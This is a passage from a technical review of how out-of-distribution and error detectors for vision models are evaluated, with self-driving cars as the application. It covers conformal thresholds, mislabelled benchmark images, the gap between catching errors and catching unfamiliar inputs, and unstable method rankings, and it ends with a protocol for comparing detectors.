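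Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on scaling. They also point out that AUTC weights both errors equally and that pushing scores towards 0 and 1 may make them worse as probabilities. They recommend reporting the two areas separately, along with both error rates at a fixed threshold. Once those error rates are known, AUTC adds little when choosing between detectors for a car.

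### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn scores into decisions with a limited error rate. It can set a threshold from valid inputs alone, without assuming that their scores follow any particular distribution. Let α be the highest acceptable false rejection rate. The developer then does the following:

1. Collect n valid inputs and keep them out of training and tuning. These are the calibration data.
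2. Calculate their scores and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, as the threshold.
4. Reject any new input that scores above it.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets an OOD threshold from ranked calibration scores. With 999 calibration scores and an α of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. If a new valid input resembles the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The system rejects the input only if its score ranks in the top ten, which has a 1% probability.

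Strict limits require a lot of calibration data. For an α of 0.01%, n must be at least 9,999, and at that minimum the threshold is the highest calibration score. With fewer scores, step 3 gives a rank higher than n, and only a threshold that accepts everything is sure to meet the limit. A limit of one flagged frame an hour, at ten frames a second, requires at least 35,999 calibration frames. An hour of driving produces that many, but they come from one road on one day and mostly repeat each other, so they don't represent the next hour's driving.

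The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, demonstrated this with more than 530,000 spare images of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, used each to set a threshold for rejecting 10% of valid images, and measured the rejection rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10% roughly as theory predicts, with an expected standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

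That scatter is harmless at 10% but not at 0.01%. With 9,999 calibration scores, the same theory gives a 37% chance that the real false rejection rate is above 0.01% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.03%. To be 95% sure of staying below 0.01%, a developer who uses the highest score as the threshold needs about 30,000 independent calibration inputs, which matches the 3/n rule.

Novello and colleagues apply a further correction, from Bates and colleagues, that makes the estimated false rejection rates conservative with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They recommend it for certification, where an overly optimistic estimate is worse than an imprecise one. They also use it to produce conservative versions of AUROC and the Outlier Exposure FPR95.

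Limiting false rejections does not limit how many unknowns the system accepts. A monitor that assigned scores at random would meet a 1% limit on false rejections but would also reject only 1% of unknowns. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that how well a method flags outliers depends on the score. In ODIN's results, the miss rate under a fixed limit on false rejections varies from 4.3% to 50.9%. A developer could calibrate on unknowns instead, but the resulting limit would apply only to unknowns like those in the sample.

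A limit on the overall rejection rate for valid inputs can also hide a high rejection rate for some of them. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes this problem in tissue images. A single threshold that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant share of the known abnormalities. The remedy was a separate threshold for each predicted class.

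The same could happen on the road. If wheelchair users made up 0.1% of a car's correct detections, the car could reject all of them and use only a tenth of a 1% limit on rejected correct detections. Separate thresholds would prevent this, but each group would need its own calibration data. For an α of 0.01%, the wheelchair-user group would need at least 9,999 correct detections.

### What the test images contain

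Even a well-chosen threshold gives misleading results if the test images have the wrong labels. The VOS benchmark, which SAFE and PLUM used, counts every detection on its COCO and OpenImages photographs as wrong. This is correct only if the photographs contain no object of a known class.

Montoya and colleagues inspected the images and found people or parts of people in 106 of them, dining tables in 142, and other known classes in four. "Person" and "dining table" are both classes in Pascal VOC, one of the benchmark's two training sets. The benchmark counts an open-set error when a detector correctly and confidently labels a person in one of these images, so a better uncertainty score can produce a worse result. Automatic filtering can't find all such cases, because the labels for a table set for dinner may list the forks, glasses and pizza but not the table.

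The detectors also found nothing in many of the images. The standard Faster R-CNN trained on VOC made no detections in 27% of the OpenImages photographs and 36% of the COCO ones. The version trained on BDD100K, a driving dataset, made none in 59% and 45%. Training with VOS lowered all four figures, to between 24% and 54%. The AUROC and FPR95 of the standard and VOS detectors therefore come from different sets of images, and neither detector is penalized for the images where it found nothing.

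AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score rejects wrong predictions, not whether the detector finds unknown objects. In one example from Montoya and colleagues, the detector misses the camels in an image and reports a car instead. Rejecting the false car improves both measures, even though the detector still misses the camels.

FindMeIfYouCan, a replacement benchmark, has 7,767 images in six sets. Images containing known classes were removed by hand, new images were added, and the unknowns for VOC were divided into near and far by how closely they resemble the known classes. The benchmark reports normalised open-set error and the recall and precision for unknowns alongside the older measures, AUROC and FPR95, which are kept because they can still count a wrong box on an unlabelled object.

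The results of uncertainty methods depend on the detector's first cut-off, which discards low-confidence boxes. A lower cut-off would leave more boxes for the uncertainty score to flag, so the method might find more unknown objects. Two methods tested at different cut-offs therefore aren't comparable, even on the same images.

### Catching errors or catching unfamiliar inputs

OOD benchmarks usually reward a monitor for rejecting images from a different dataset, whether or not the classifier gets them right. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that this conflicts with most researchers' stated goal of catching the classifier's mistakes.

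Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting classifier errors can require opposite decisions. Suppose a classifier trained without any images of snow correctly identifies a pedestrian in heavy snow. A benchmark for unfamiliar inputs may count it as correct for the monitor to reject the image, while a benchmark for errors counts it as correct to accept. If the classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a post in ordinary daylight, the correct decision is to accept the image on the first benchmark and reject it on the second.

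Jaeger and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores that researchers in different fields had mostly tested separately. They trained classifiers on six image datasets and tested them under four conditions: ordinary test images, corrupted images (such as blurred ones), unseen subclasses of known classes (such as a new breed of ape), and entirely new classes. Not every dataset had every condition. They evaluated the scores with AURC, which counts each accepted mistake, and averaged most results over five training runs.

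No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the full range of test conditions. On ordinary images and under every kind of shift except new classes, the best or nearly best score was either the classifier's highest softmax probability or that probability averaged over 50 passes with dropout. Which of the two was better varied a great deal. For one network on shifted tissue images, plain confidence had an AURC of 0.0625 and the averaged version had 0.304 (lower is better).

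Scores designed for OOD detection did better on new classes, mainly those that looked very different from the known ones. One of these scores, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average for the nearest known class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. The table compares it with plain confidence for a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100. The values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

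| Test images | Highest confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from tinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes from SVHN | 456 | 470 |

Based on this table, a developer who expects mostly fog and blur would choose softmax confidence, and one who expects mostly new objects would probably choose the distance. But AURC has the flaw that Traub and colleagues later described, so the ranking of methods with similar scores is less certain than the finding that softmax confidence performs well overall.

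The study also found that rounding can put softmax confidence at a disadvantage. At the usual 32-bit precision, very high confidences round to exactly 1, so the system can no longer rank those predictions. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the vision transformer's predictions. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for catching errors from 85.9% to 94.9%, a bigger gain than those reported for many new methods. A new score may therefore look better than it is if the softmax baseline was affected by rounding.

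Changes to the classifier can also affect a comparison. ConfidNet, a small network trained to predict whether a classifier is right, ranked errors better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than confidence averaged over runs with random parts of the classifier switched off. But the switching-off also made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to catch. When both accuracy and error ranking were counted, averaged confidence performed better on ordinary images from both datasets.

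### Is OOD detection measuring the wrong thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither logit-based nor distance-based scores directly measure whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. Logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and distance-based scores measure whether the image's features are unusual. A classifier trained on cars and trucks learns only what separates cars from trucks. A dog may share the features that mark a truck, and nothing in the training would have taught the network to tell them apart.

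A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced nearly the same features for dogs as for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The networks also gave uncertain predictions for familiar images that showed several objects, which made these images hard to distinguish from unfamiliar ones.

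To see how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the largest network they tested, this "oracle" had an AUROC below 95% on a difficult set, although it had trained on unfamiliar images that no real monitor would have. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That may be too strong, because their oracle is linear and a nonlinear classifier might do better.

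Their practical conclusion is easier to accept. Many changes to an image, such as noise or a different camera, should not affect the answer, so it is better to build a network that handles them correctly than a monitor that flags them. Some methods for detecting unknowns make the network worse at handling these changes. Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about unrelated photographs, lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on images with such changes.

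For new classes, though, the conflict between catching errors and catching unfamiliar inputs mostly disappears. A classifier without a class for sheep is wrong about every sheep, so each unknown it accepts is also an error. Jaeger and colleagues recognise this, and when they test new classes they leave out ordinary misclassifications to measure how well a score separates unknowns from correct predictions. They also accept that some tasks, such as finding anomalies in unlabelled data, have no classifier whose errors could be counted.

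There are two further reasons to flag unknowns in their own right. First, an object detector may miss an unknown object completely, which leaves no prediction to judge right or wrong. Second, accuracy measured in tested conditions is poor evidence of accuracy in untested ones. If a car has only driven in dry weather, its developer doesn't know how often it will be right in snow, and one correct prediction about a pedestrian in snow isn't enough to establish that.

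*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) combines the two aims. It tests three networks that label every pixel of a street scene and were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset recorded mainly in German cities. The tests used Cityscapes and three other driving datasets from Germany, the United States and Israel. The system accepted or rejected each pixel's label based on a Mahalanobis distance for that pixel.

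In this evaluation, a dataset counts as in-distribution if some threshold keeps the risk at or below 15% while the system still labels at least half of the pixels. Risk is one minus the overlap between the predicted and true areas, and both limits are only examples. The monitor reduced risk considerably even on datasets from outside the training set, but left some pixels unlabelled. A car would need one threshold that met both limits on every dataset, which is a harder test than finding a suitable threshold for each.

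### Whether rankings hold across datasets

The evidence for a general ranking of uncertainty methods is weak, though one would save developers a lot of testing. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared softmax confidence, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and POD, a distance-based method the paper introduced, on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, with the same network and training procedure throughout. Whichever two methods were compared, neither had the higher AUROC on all 16 dataset pairs.

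ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance each beat softmax confidence fairly consistently, on 14 pairs. Most of these pairs involved very different new classes, on which OOD methods also did well in the study by Jaeger and colleagues. The order of the leading methods was less stable. The Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the networks were trained on all the data, but on only three when they were trained on a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the large amount of data the Mahalanobis distance needs to estimate many feature correlations.

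Tuning also affected how the methods ranked. POD beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs when neither had access to unfamiliar images. When ODIN could use samples of such images to choose its settings, the two methods won eight pairs each. An evaluator could therefore present POD as clearly better than ODIN or just as good, depending on whether ODIN was tuned on these samples, and readers may not notice which was done.

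Two invented datasets show why the best method can depend on the dataset. In one, the unknowns lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two known classes. Softmax confidence is highest for these inputs, so its AUROC is 0%, while distance to the nearest training example gets 100%. In the other, the unknowns lie close to the boundary and to a few stray valid points. Softmax confidence gets 100% there, and distance gets 32.5%.

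Object detectors show the same kind of reversal. Montoya and colleagues tested a logit-based energy score and the Mahalanobis distance with Faster R-CNN, using unknowns from COCO. The FPR95 figures follow ODIN's convention, so they measure the share of detections on unfamiliar images that the system accepts.

| Training data | Unknowns | Energy: AUROC | Energy: FPR95 | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: FPR95 |
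|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Near | 86.5% | 45.5% | 59.8% | 95.9% |
| VOC | Far | 82.3% | 56.2% | 64.9% | 95.5% |
| BDD100K | Farther | 72.4% | 64.4% | 89.5% | 48.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance was close to useless at this threshold when the detector was trained on VOC, but clearly better than energy when it was trained on BDD100K. The training data and the unknown objects both changed between these comparisons, so the results don't establish that distances work for very strange objects and logits for familiar-looking ones. Much of the reversal may come from the detector's training rather than from the objects, because going from near to far unknowns with VOC reduced the gap in AUROC only from 27 points to 17.

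These studies mostly compare methods by AUROC, which can favour a different method from the one that works best when errors must be rare. None of them tests whether rankings at 1% or 5% OSR are more stable across datasets than AUROC rankings. Until someone does, a developer has little choice but to test the candidate methods on the intended detector, with data from the intended roads.

### A protocol for comparing methods

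The following steps would avoid most of these problems. They are written for object detectors but apply to whole images with small changes.

1. Give every method the same detections. Run one detector with one first cut-off, save its boxes, logits and features, and calculate all the scores from them, using 64-bit precision for softmax. If a method retrains the detector or merges boxes from several runs, compare absolute numbers of accepted errors and correct detections as well, because each method then has its own set of errors.

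2. Tune without the test unknowns. *Catalyst* (2026) chooses a setting by adding random noise to valid images and treating the results as unknowns. Misclassified known objects, which Miller and colleagues used for GMM-Det, are another substitute. Real unknowns from separate classes are probably closer to what a car will meet than noise is. Give every method, including the simple baselines, the same tuning data and a similar amount of effort. Li and colleagues found that choosing features with knowledge of the unknowns raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten points on average, and that features chosen for one set of unknowns could make results on another set worse.

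3. Fix one threshold per method before opening the test set, and use it for every kind of unknown. A conformal threshold is suitable if the requirement is a limit on false rejections. If the requirement is a limit on accepted unknowns, set the threshold on the tuning unknowns and report how far the OSR on the test unknowns differs from the target. Full curves are still worth publishing for readers with other requirements.

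4. Train each network several times from different random starting points, and report the spread. Jaeger and colleagues increased their usual five runs to ten for a tissue dataset because its results varied so much. For each run, set the threshold again by the same rule. Otherwise the comparison includes errors from a threshold that belongs to a different network.

5. Test near and far unknowns separately, and include ordinary changes such as rain and new cameras. An average over all of them depends on how many images of each kind the test happens to contain. Check the images by hand for known classes, and keep the training data the same when comparing near with far.

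6. Report both error rates at the chosen threshold, with the number of errors behind each. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes, and give an interval for the difference between two methods on the same scenes. Count the unknown objects that the detector missed as well, and give normalised open-set error, so that a detector doesn't benefit from overlooking things.

7. Report accuracy on known objects, in both ordinary and changed conditions, and the running time on the hardware that the vehicle will use.
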